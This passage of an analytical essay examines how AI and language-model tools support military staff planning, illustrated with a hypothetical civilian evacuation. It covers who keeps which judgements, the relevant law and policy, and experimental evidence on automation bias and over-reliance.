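| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The numbers moved in a sensible direction, so the model was responding consistently to its inputs. This doesn't prove that its logic was sound, although the article says it does, because a model using badly wrong combat tables could respond just as consistently. No independent evidence showed that 75% was right, and the same staff judged that short prompts gave more realistic results from a single war game with no comparison group.

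The exchange about air support is the more valuable result. The officers discovered an unstated assumption because they disagreed with an answer and asked why. The evacuation staff could use a model the same way by asking it to rule on an attack against the small harbour, then questioning what it assumed about the guards.

### Generating new options

COA-GPT, which the Army Research Laboratory introduced in 2024, handled an earlier step by producing courses of action for a staff to check. The commander supplied the mission as text and images, the model proposed courses of action within seconds, and the commander could ask for changes in ordinary language. Its developers tested it in a military version of the game StarCraft II, against programs that had learned by trial and error. The test showed that a general language model could produce playable plans quickly. But the game was far simpler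 than a real operation, and beating other software does not show that the tool would help a staff.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes the suite of tools that the laboratory hoped this would lead to. The tools would run throughout an operation, updating the predicted outcome of the current plan and generating branches as new information arrived. The paper illustrates this vision with fictional soldiers and does not test such a system.

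Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) still called COA-GPT experimental, and it remained a testbed in July 2026. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that would combine fixed rules, trained models and language models, and cover an operation from the first intelligence work to the review afterwards. They note that secrecy leaves few public evaluations of complete systems. US Air Force experiments comparing software with human teams provide more evidence about the quality of the options.

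Britain's Machine Speed Command and Control project (2021 to 2024) started with the question of which parts of planning were worth changing. Turner and colleagues generated 65 concepts, chose eight with defence officials and tested working AI agents for two of them. Two former planners tried one of these, a tool for predicting how governments and other groups would react, on the 1943 invasion of Sicily.

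The other agent proposed "decisive conditions", meaning changes in the situation that would bring the force closer to its goal. It was supposed to derive them from weaknesses identified in earlier analysis, but the team had too little data on those, so it worked mainly from the desired end state. The planners found some suggestions too deductive and others too tactical, and spent extra time working out where the suggestions had come from. Other suggestions were new and useful, and even the weaker ones prompted the planners to defend or revise their own ideas.

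Turner and colleagues conclude that planners and agents did better together than either would have done alone. They relied on observation and interviews and did not measure planners and agents working separately, so they cannot establish this. The planners knew the scenario well and faced no time pressure, and people stood in for part of the software. Turner and colleagues recommend further tests with unfamiliar scenarios, outside planners and sparse data. Both tools supported mission analysis at the start of planning, so the results provide little evidence about repairing a plan on Day 4.

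### Continuous evaluation and stable orders

If software can check a plan against every new report, a headquarters could in principle revise the plan just as often. Some writers want to reorganise the staff to make use of this. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three AI-supported staff designs, Networked, Relational and Adaptive. They rate the Adaptive staff, which plans continuously, as the most effective and resilient. They also want officers who can check the software's recommendations and take over if the networks fail.

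Their study drew on research and workshops, which can expose weaknesses in a design but cannot show how a real headquarters would perform after several days with little sleep. The Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at the software vendor Scale AI. Both facts are reasons to want an independent trial, though neither makes the ranking wrong.

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) argue that teams of AI agents could let planners adapt even their objectives as the situation changes. They base this on the importance of surprise and speed, citing examples such as Finland's mobile defence in the Winter War of 1939. The argument is conceptual, and the Finnish example arguably also supports giving local commanders freedom within a stable plan.

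One objection to frequent revision is that subordinates cannot carry out a plan that keeps changing. They stop preparing thoroughly because they expect another change, and units that miss a message keep following an old version. Frequent revision also makes a headquarters react to noise, since many reports are wrong or describe brief fluctuations.

McDowell and colleagues favour continuous updating, but they suggest that habits which look inefficient, such as repeating orders and restating them in different forms, exist to give everyone the same understanding. Software that removes those habits could damage the coordination it is meant to improve. In one of their fictional scenes, a major under attack must choose between two new plans. The first would achieve the whole mission, but a battalion far to the west probably does not have it among its options. The second would achieve less, but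 nearly every unit probably has it near the top of its list. The first plan becomes workable only when another officer gets a message through the jamming.

A headquarters can answer much of the objection by evaluating the plan continuously but rarely changing orders. The software recalculates with every report, and the staff keeps a revised order ready. The commander issues it only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of changing and the evidence is likely to hold.

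Suppose that on Day 5 the salvage crew says the port has reopened, after two earlier announcements that turned out to be wrong. Moving the guards and buses there from the small harbour would take half a day and cost 100 places. The port can load 400 more people a day than the harbour, so the move would pay for itself after six hours of loading. A survey boat can check the channel within six hours. If the port really is open, waiting for the boat costs 100 places. If it is still blocked, moving at once costs 100 places on the way there and 100 on the way back. With *p* as the chance that the port is open, moving at once pays when:

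*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 200, or *p* > 2/3

After two false announcements, few staffs would be that confident, so the orders should stay as they are until the boat reports. A headquarters that had acted on both earlier announcements would already have lost 400 places. But if somebody opens fire on the small harbour, the convoys should stop at once, without waiting for a second report, because the danger is immediate.

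## Which judgements stay with the commander

On Day 4 of the evacuation, the commander must choose between flying everyone out, which takes 10.5 days, and also using the small harbour, which takes seven days but spreads the guards thinly. Software can calculate both durations almost instantly. It can also rank the two plans, and the ranking will look as reliable as the durations even though it depends on how much danger the commander will accept to save time. A headquarters needs to decide beforehand which of these tasks to give the software.

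### Who does what

| Task | What software can contribute | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Checks the draft intent against orders from above | The commander, within the mission received |
| Ranking priorities | Shows what each ranking would give up | The commander |
| Accepting risk | Estimates chances and consequences | The commander, up to limits set by superiors |
| Judging lawfulness and proportionality | Finds protected sites and estimates civilian harm | Whoever plans, approves or carries out the attack, with legal advice |
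| Creating courses of action | Drafts options and criticises the staff's own | The staff proposes and the commander chooses |
| Estimating | Does most of the calculation | The staff section that owns the subject |
| Checking | Compares the plan with orders, data and itself | A named officer, who confirms the result |

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives a fictional example of how the top rows might work. An AI adviser called "Niner+" has trained for years alongside the commander of a battlegroup, a force of 600 to 1,200 troops. It checks the commander's draft intent for logic and against the higher headquarters' orders, and warns when risks exceed an acceptable level. In the evacuation, such a check might show that the staff has planned for 6,000 people when its orders cover every civilian who asks to leave. The commander would then have to widen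 the plan or ask for a narrower mission.

Judging proportionality is harder to divide. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Suppose a faction fires on the ships from beside a clinic. Software can locate the clinic and estimate how many people are inside. Some armed forces already computerise such estimates, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ICRC accepts these estimates as one source of information but holds that a person must judge whether the attack is lawful. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on models could crowd out this judgement and make civilian harm seem normal.

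Besides calculation, estimating involves choices, such as which accidents count as serious. The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, a mistake in one can compound through the whole process. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for each figure, even if no person calculated it.

People disagree most about creating courses of action. Programs such as COA-GPT generate them in seconds, while some staffs keep the work for themselves.

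### Three orders at Fort Polk

A brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division kept judgement with people during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, described the rotation for Modern War Institute in April 2026. The brigade wrote three complete orders in about 23 hours each, while leaving two-thirds of the planning time to its subordinate units.

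The staff used AI for five jobs:

- **Extraction.** A tool listed the tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines in the division's order. The brigade sent its battalions a full warning order within an hour.
- **Drafting the mission analysis.** Another tool produced a structured draft, and officers still judged the assumptions, essential tasks and risks.
- **Turning speech into an order.** The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at the map for twenty minutes while colleagues added details. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft in the Army's format.
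- **Keeping documents consistent.** AI drafted the timelines and other products that had to change whenever the concept changed.
- **Questioning.** The brigade's executive officer asked for awkward questions, such as what would happen to the fire support if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them to a staff meeting.

The plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand, with the commander and the operations officer. People also wrote the commander's intent, chose the decisive operation, authorised fires, accepted risk and signed the orders.

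The AI output contained wrong unit names, control measures that were not in the original order and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume that a polished draft had been checked. The officers do not report the number of errors or how long the checking took, and they cannot know which errors everyone missed.

They call the small role of AI in developing courses of action their most important finding, but it resulted from a decision not to ask the software for any. The rotation therefore cannot show that the software's ideas would have been worse than the plans officer's.

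### Competing descriptions at US Forces Japan

Planners at US Forces Japan let AI closer to the central concept when they used it to plan the command's transformation, as Denzel (2026) describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner on that staff, says they worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through Maven on classified networks.

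The headquarters has to maintain military readiness, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at once and under different authorities. The planners asked the models to describe the headquarters' roles, missions and functions in a single framework. Each framework was coherent but failed at some point, usually by making one role serve another. The planners could easily generate new versions and compare where each one failed. They concluded that no single framework was adequate and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

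Denzel thinks staffs should use AI to show the commander several framings and where each one fails. A tidy plan that gives every objective equal weight is dangerous because a staff may brief it before anyone has decided what matters most. Denzel has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision.

Denzel argues that this failure is structural and that better data or prompts cannot fix it, which seems only half right. The models tend to produce balanced plans, and a planner could probably counter that by asking for a plan with one main effort and stated sacrifices. But a better prompt cannot commit the command to those sacrifices. The account also comes from one participant, with no comparison to a staff that worked without AI.

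### Three arguments for human judgement

Writers on command often combine three arguments for leaving a judgement to a person: that people make it better, that only people can be held responsible for it, and that only a lawful commander has the authority to make it. These arguments should be kept separate because better software weakens only the first.

The Fort Polk officers describe understanding the problem, accepting risk and deciding as work "no machine can adequately perform". That may be true today, but it is a claim about skill and could become false. There is little evidence either way. Models did poorly on unstated judgements in MA-Bench, but no human staff took the same test. The Cove article points out that commanders get tired, have preconceptions and can be swayed by what they have already lost.

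Software may struggle in war because, as the ICRC notes, opponents deliberately change their behaviour, so training data can lose its value soon after fighting begins. But a commander's experience of the last war becomes outdated for the same reason. A headquarters has to compare software with commanders separately for each task, and again whenever the models change. If skill were the only consideration, it should hand over each judgement as soon as software proved reliably better at it.

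The Cove article adds a complication it calls cognitive debt. A commander who relies on an AI adviser every day gets less practice, so the software's advantage may grow partly because the commander's own judgement is getting worse. That decline matters most when the power or data link fails and the commander has to decide without the software.

Responsibility stays with the commander, who, unlike software, can face a court, an inquiry or dismissal. According to the ICRC, the duty to comply with the law falls on the people using a system, not on the system itself. This would be true even if the system had a perfect record.

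The argument lets commanders delegate some of the work, since they already answer for decisions based on other people's estimates. But it requires somebody who could understand the judgement, question it and refuse it. Otherwise, the person who signs the order takes the blame for something they never controlled.

Responsibility can also be a reason to use software. Another article in The Cove, on command responsibility in algorithmic targeting, says that the law's "reasonable commander" test still applies. A commander who ignored a reliable system's warning that the clinic was full would have more to explain than one who had no such system.

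**Authority.** The authority to give orders comes from a government through the chain of command. A retired admiral may understand evacuations better than anyone in the task force but cannot order a ship to sail, and neither can software, however good its advice.

This argument depends on rules that governments can change. Commanders can also delegate decisions, for instance by letting software reschedule ships whenever a berth closes. Authority therefore determines who may make or delegate a decision, but not whether delegating it is wise. Some decisions are also outside the commander's authority. If the host government withdraws its consent, only governments can decide whether the force stays, however sure the commander is of the right answer.

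The Cove article describes a case in which skill and legal responsibility point to different decision-makers. The battlegroup's commander is killed, and the successor inherits Niner+, software with far more knowledge of the unit. On skill alone, there might be a stronger case for letting the software decide. Legally, the successor takes command at once and answers for every order. But if the new commander instinctively defers to Niner+, the software is in command in practice, despite the successor's legal authority.

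For a convoy's travel time, accuracy is nearly all that matters, so the staff can use whichever source is more accurate. Better estimates also help the commander decide how much danger civilians should face, but that decision stays with the commander, regardless of who or what produced the estimates.

### Seven days or ten and a half

Suppose the staff estimates a 3% chance of a serious accident if the force uses both the airfield and the small harbour, mainly because boarding small craft is dangerous. The airfield alone carries a 1% chance. Let *w* be the number of days of delay the commander would accept to remove one percentage point of risk. Each plan then has a score in days, and lower is better:

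Airfield and harbour: 7 + 3*w*

Airfield alone: 10.5 + *w*

The scores are equal when 2*w* = 3.5, or *w* = 1.75. A commander who would accept two days' delay to remove one point should choose the airfield alone, but one who would accept only one day should add the harbour.

Data can inform this exchange rate. The slower plan's extra 3.5 days all fall after the ceasefire agreement expires on Day 10. If the chance of an attack as harmful as the accident is 1% on each of those days, waiting adds about 3.5 percentage points of risk. The total risk is then about 4.5% with the airfield alone and 3% with the harbour added, so adding the harbour is safer as well as faster. The two plans carry equal risk when the daily chance of attack is 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.57%. The intelligence section can try to estimate whether the real chance is higher or lower.

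Even with a perfect estimate, the commander would still have to judge how bad an attack would be compared with an accident. The calculation treats an attack on people who are waiting as no worse than an accident to people the force itself put in a boat. If the commander thinks the attack would be twice as bad, the break-even chance of an attack falls to about 0.29% a day. The commander could learn from records of earlier evacuations what other commanders chose, but would still have to judge whether to choose the same.

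Any program that combines time and risk in one score uses a value for *w*, even if nobody discussed it. At one day per point of risk, adding the harbour has the better (lower) score, 10 to 11.5. At three days per point, the airfield alone has the better score, 13.5 to 16. If a language model only names the better plan, its choice still implies a range for *w*. Before looking at any ranking, the staff should therefore ask for the durations and risks separately and find out who set *w*.

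### When software has already framed the choice

The most serious objection to this division of work is that the commander's final approval may decide very little. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that by the time a strike comes up for approval, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to choose. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

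The evacuation shows how this could happen without any error. Suppose small craft could use the harbour only in daylight, moving 100 people a day instead of 200. The harbour and airfield together would then move 500 people a day, so evacuating the remaining 4,200 would take 8.4 days. Suppose also that avoiding night boarding cuts the chance of a serious accident to 1.5%.

| Plan | Duration | Chance of a serious accident | Best if removing one point of risk is worth |
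|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield and harbour | 7 days | 3% | Less than 0.9 days |
| Airfield, with harbour in daylight | 8.4 days | 1.5% | 0.9 to 4.2 days |
| Airfield alone | 10.5 days | 1% | More than 4.2 days |

If the software shows only the fastest plan and the safest one, the commander never sees the plan between them. A commander who would accept up to two days' delay for a given reduction in risk could choose freely between the two plans shown and sign the order, but either would be worse than the middle plan.

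Human staffs also discard options before a briefing, but the commander can ask the officers what they rejected, and one of them may have argued for a rejected option. The Cove article suggests that AI could weaken this check. A commander who has worked with Niner+ for years may trust it over an intelligence captain who arrived last month, and the staff's dissent would gradually stop mattering. The problem gets worse if people also tend to defer to machines.

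It is harder to say how often this happens. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) states that decision-support systems in intelligence work have already narrowed the options people see before any human review, but it names no system and gives no measurements.

One approach is for the commander to shape the problem before the software begins. Armies have a precedent in mission command, in which the commander sets the intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* stresses that only the intent should be centralised. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, from INSS, a research institute at the same university, describes a similar role, "human-near-the-loop", in which people influence the framing, thresholds and intent.

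This takes little time and catches the problem where it begins. But an intent such as "move everyone to safety quickly" leaves open whether a 3% risk is acceptable. A subordinate who notices the gap will often ask, and shares enough training with the commander to guess sensibly, whereas software may assume an answer without flagging it.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checks at set levels of escalation, outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that they can audit. Military planning already has natural places for such checks, since the commander approves the mission analysis and later chooses a course of action.

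Where the checks occur matters more than how many there are. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would give AI more latitude in gathering and classifying intelligence, but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. That makes sense for preventing unlawful strikes, but it does little to address the framing problem, because how AI gathers and classifies intelligence shapes what the commander later sees. For the evacuation, a more useful check would come just before the software discards options, and would show the commander which plans it rejected and why.

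**Preferences built into the software.** A May 2026 essay in *Breaking Defense* originated the proposal to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that govern every automated step, so that the software does not have to stop for human input. The proposal is called Synthesized Command and Control, a name Annett and Giordano had used a month earlier for their scheme of checks.

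The essay expresses this in terms from signal processing. A(*f*) describes a system's behaviour at different frequencies. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies stand for rapid reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part of A(*f*) to give S(*f*), the system's actual behaviour. The essay is inconsistent about S(*f*), however, because the caption to its diagram defines it as supervisory constraints.

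Annett and Giordano also seem to confuse how quickly something changes with how much it matters. Gunfire at the small harbour is a sudden local event, but it affects the whole purpose of the evacuation. They give no worked example or test of their model and do not explain how a staff would turn "protect the civilians" into a function of frequency.

A simpler version of this idea works. The commander could tell the software to treat one percentage point of risk as worth two days, and the software would apply that rate consistently to thousands of possible plans. But the commander chose the rate while the ceasefire was holding, and might choose differently after an attack. A stored preference is in effect an assumption about what the commander would want, so like other planning assumptions it needs an owner and an expiry date. If a contractor sets the rate, the contractor is making that judgement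 instead of the commander.

These replies work better together than alone. The commander can first state the purpose and any absolute limits, such as a maximum risk of 4%. The software can then discard any plan that is both slower and riskier than another, which requires no exchange rate between time and risk. It can show the remaining plans with the range of rates that favours each, as in the table above. Before the briefing, one officer should sketch a plan without seeing the software's list. This adds perhaps an hour and gives the commander a chance to notice an option missing from the list.

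### What law and policy require

International humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a war may fight, regulates the people who use military AI but does not specifically prohibit or regulate the AI itself. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* treats autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action, as a separate concern from systems that help people decide.

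The ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and restrict all others. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president repeated the call for binding rules in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

The ICRC is more permissive about decision support, and thinks careful use could reduce harm to civilians. It has published 16 preliminary recommendations, which it presented at its event *AI in Military Decision Making*. They have no legal force of their own. In them, the ICRC advises armed forces to use a system only for tasks on which they have tested it, to let users challenge its output and to keep it out of nuclear command and control.

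Some of the underlying duties are legally binding. Whoever plans, approves or carries out an attack must judge whether it is lawful using all the information reasonably available, not just the software's output. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons and methods of warfare. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. The ICRC interprets this duty to review as covering decision-support systems that are part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It recommends similar reviews for all systems that inform decisions to use force or detain people.

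On that reading, a program that schedules evacuation convoys would not need a legal review. If the staff began using it to choose which guns near the port to strike, it would need one, and the ICRC would want it retested for the new task.

Some campaigners think these safeguards are too weak. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until new rules exist. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, says armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. Both concerns are less serious when AI draws up a convoy timetable, but the same software may also recommend targets.

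American policy is also more specific about weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in the use of lethal force, but Annett and Giordano complain that it does not explain how to achieve this. US commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* distinguish AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of modern AI into wider military operations is now a more urgent issue than weapon autonomy. For ordinary planning, the relevant policy is the department's general framework for responsible AI, which the Fort Polk officers cite. It calls for traceable, reliable and governable systems, with people accountable for their use.

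The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, adopted in December 2024, covers weapons as well as systems that support military operations, but it does not bind states.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would not cover the thousands of planning decisions made before an operation is launched.

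China's official account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the leaders. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even Bessent's broader wording does not specify at what stage a person must be involved, so a commander who simply approved the software's top-ranked plan would appear to satisfy it.

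## Over-reliance on machine advice and how staffs guard against it

A commander who keeps the final decision can still get it wrong by trusting software too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these errors, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

### Four problems that look alike

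Four different problems can make a staff depend too much on software, and each leaves a different sign.

| Problem | What happens | Sign in the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early suggestion limits the alternatives people later consider | The software first proposes flying everyone out. Every later option is another airlift, and nobody mentions the small harbour |
| Automation bias | People accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement | The timetable allows one hour for the drive to the airfield. An officer knows the last convoy took two, but leaves it at one |
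| Fluent error | Confident, well-written text hides a mistake, so nobody looks for contrary evidence | A polished summary says the host government has agreed to flights. Nobody opens the letter, which covers only ships and troops |
| Loss of skill | People stop practising a task because software does it | The network fails and nobody can rework the convoy timetable by hand |

Planners can anchor on a workable suggestion, such as flying everyone out, as well as on a mistaken one. Anchoring can also affect several people at once. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper warning that wide use of language models can make people's thinking more alike. If three planners each ask the same model for a fresh idea, all three may propose an airlift.

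The staff can tell automation bias from fluent error by asking whether anybody had evidence against the advice at the time. The officer who remembered the slow convoy had some, but the officers who read the summary had none, because it gave them no reason to look. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations.

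### The wargame of 18 July 2025

Wilcox and Metcalf give a rare description of a planning team relying on bad advice, during a US Army War College wargame on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for theatre army staffs and were working on a scenario for US Army Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the team from using generative AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team asked Scale AI's Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

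The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the delay nearly made the team lose.

The remark is a clear case of automation bias, because the team had already found the flaw. The lost half hour is harder to classify. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute it to anchoring, but the players may have believed a plausible plan without checking it, which would be fluent error. The account does not record whether the players considered alternatives during that time.

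This evidence comes from one team, with no control group. A team working without software might also need half an hour to notice that its plan required ships it did not have. The players did find the flaw, so the game is also an example of people catching a machine's mistake.

### What experiments have measured

In the largest early experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

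People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI may therefore make people more deferential to it. But these figures measure only how much people relied on the AI. They don't measure how often it misled them, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

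Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to measuring that in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

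Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages are calculated from all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). This is a good reason to tell officers honestly what testing a tool has had.

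Training may explain the cadets' results, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

**Rejecting good advice.** Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. The true rates are probably much lower. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. They say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials looks too large for that. Four of the nine experimental conditions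 involved AI advice, so the number of easy rounds with such advice should be about:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

The advice was right at random, so it should have agreed with the first answer in about half of those rounds. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds where the two agreed. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice. Including these rounds would also make the over-reliance rates somewhat too low, because nobody can switch to a wrong answer they have already given. The gap between cadets and civilians should remain, since the civilians probably started with more wrong answers and so had fewer chances to be misled.

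An Israeli study gives better evidence of distrust in software than of over-reliance on it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting tool. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this is a single study with clear limitations. The experiments compared trust in two sources, so they can't show whether participants approved too many strikes whichever source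 they used.

Trainee officers in Australia seemed to ignore AI labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 of them twelve short films each and asked whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' answers, although the margins of error leave room for a moderate effect. The researchers had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which could explain the result. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), limits its conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can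 see.

The evidence from senior officers covers their attitudes, not their behaviour. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imagined AI systems (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). They trusted systems more when the purpose was non-lethal, a person kept some control and international rules applied. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* puts the sample at nearly 100 officers and cautions that it does not represent the US military.

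Rejecting correct machine advice and relying too heavily on automation have both contributed to deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. In 2003 two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame a series of human and machine failures, including a faulty automated aid and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

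None of these experiments gave participants a plan to check. Over-reliance may well be worse in planning, because an officer can't judge whether a seven-day timetable will work as easily as a cadet can compare an aircraft's wing with a picture. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Staff may therefore be more likely to accept a plan monitor's mistake if it has been right for the previous nine days.

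A monitor that gives no warning can also mislead people. In the evacuation, an embarkation officer might notice the harbour tugs leaving but say nothing because the display still shows the port as usable. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this kind of failure because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Do commanders lose their intuition?

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make the fullest case against over-reliance in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026). They start from what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confusing situation quickly and see what matters. Officers develop this ability by repeatedly making judgements under uncertainty. If they defer to software instead, the next generation of commanders may never develop it.

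That is plausible, but it rests on theory, since Brittain-Hale and Soldaat do not measure any commander's intuition before and after a period of using AI. They cite research in which people accepted 60–80% of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong, but this measures deference rather than lost skill. The rate is also far above the 8.3% that Kahn and colleagues estimated for cadets, though the tasks may have little in common.

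Wilcox and Metcalf likewise predict that users who become comfortable with AI will think less critically, but they do not measure this effect. Dobos and colleagues discuss the fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical choices to software lose the ability to make them. Their experiment could not detect this because it did not follow participants over time.

Software could also make commanders better. If it lets a commander play five war games in the time one used to take, the commander may get more practice, provided that a person still makes the decisions. To find out, researchers would have to test commanders without the software, let some of them use it for several months and then test everyone again. For now, the worry is a good enough reason to take precautions that need little time or money, but it isn't evidence that commanders have become worse.

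### How speed reduces checking

Software can produce documents much faster than a headquarters can find people to check them. Suppose the evacuation plan has eight parts that AI helps to draft, such as the flight schedule, convoy timetable and medical annex, and that a proper check of each takes 20 minutes. If the software redrafts all eight every hour and one officer checks them, the officer has:

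60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 minutes for each part

The officer can either check three parts properly or glance at all eight. Checking only the versions that will be issued as orders removes most of this problem.

People may also check machine advice less well when rushed. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, mental limits and opaque software can combine to leave people with only a marginal role in decisions they formally control. Haste also makes anchoring worse. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights one building, and everyone then looks at that building.

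The US operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has made the time available for checking machine advice a public issue, though in targeting (choosing and approving what to strike) rather than planning. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with help from the Maven Smart System, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said in March that people would always make the final decisions but that AI could do in seconds work that takes hours or days (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

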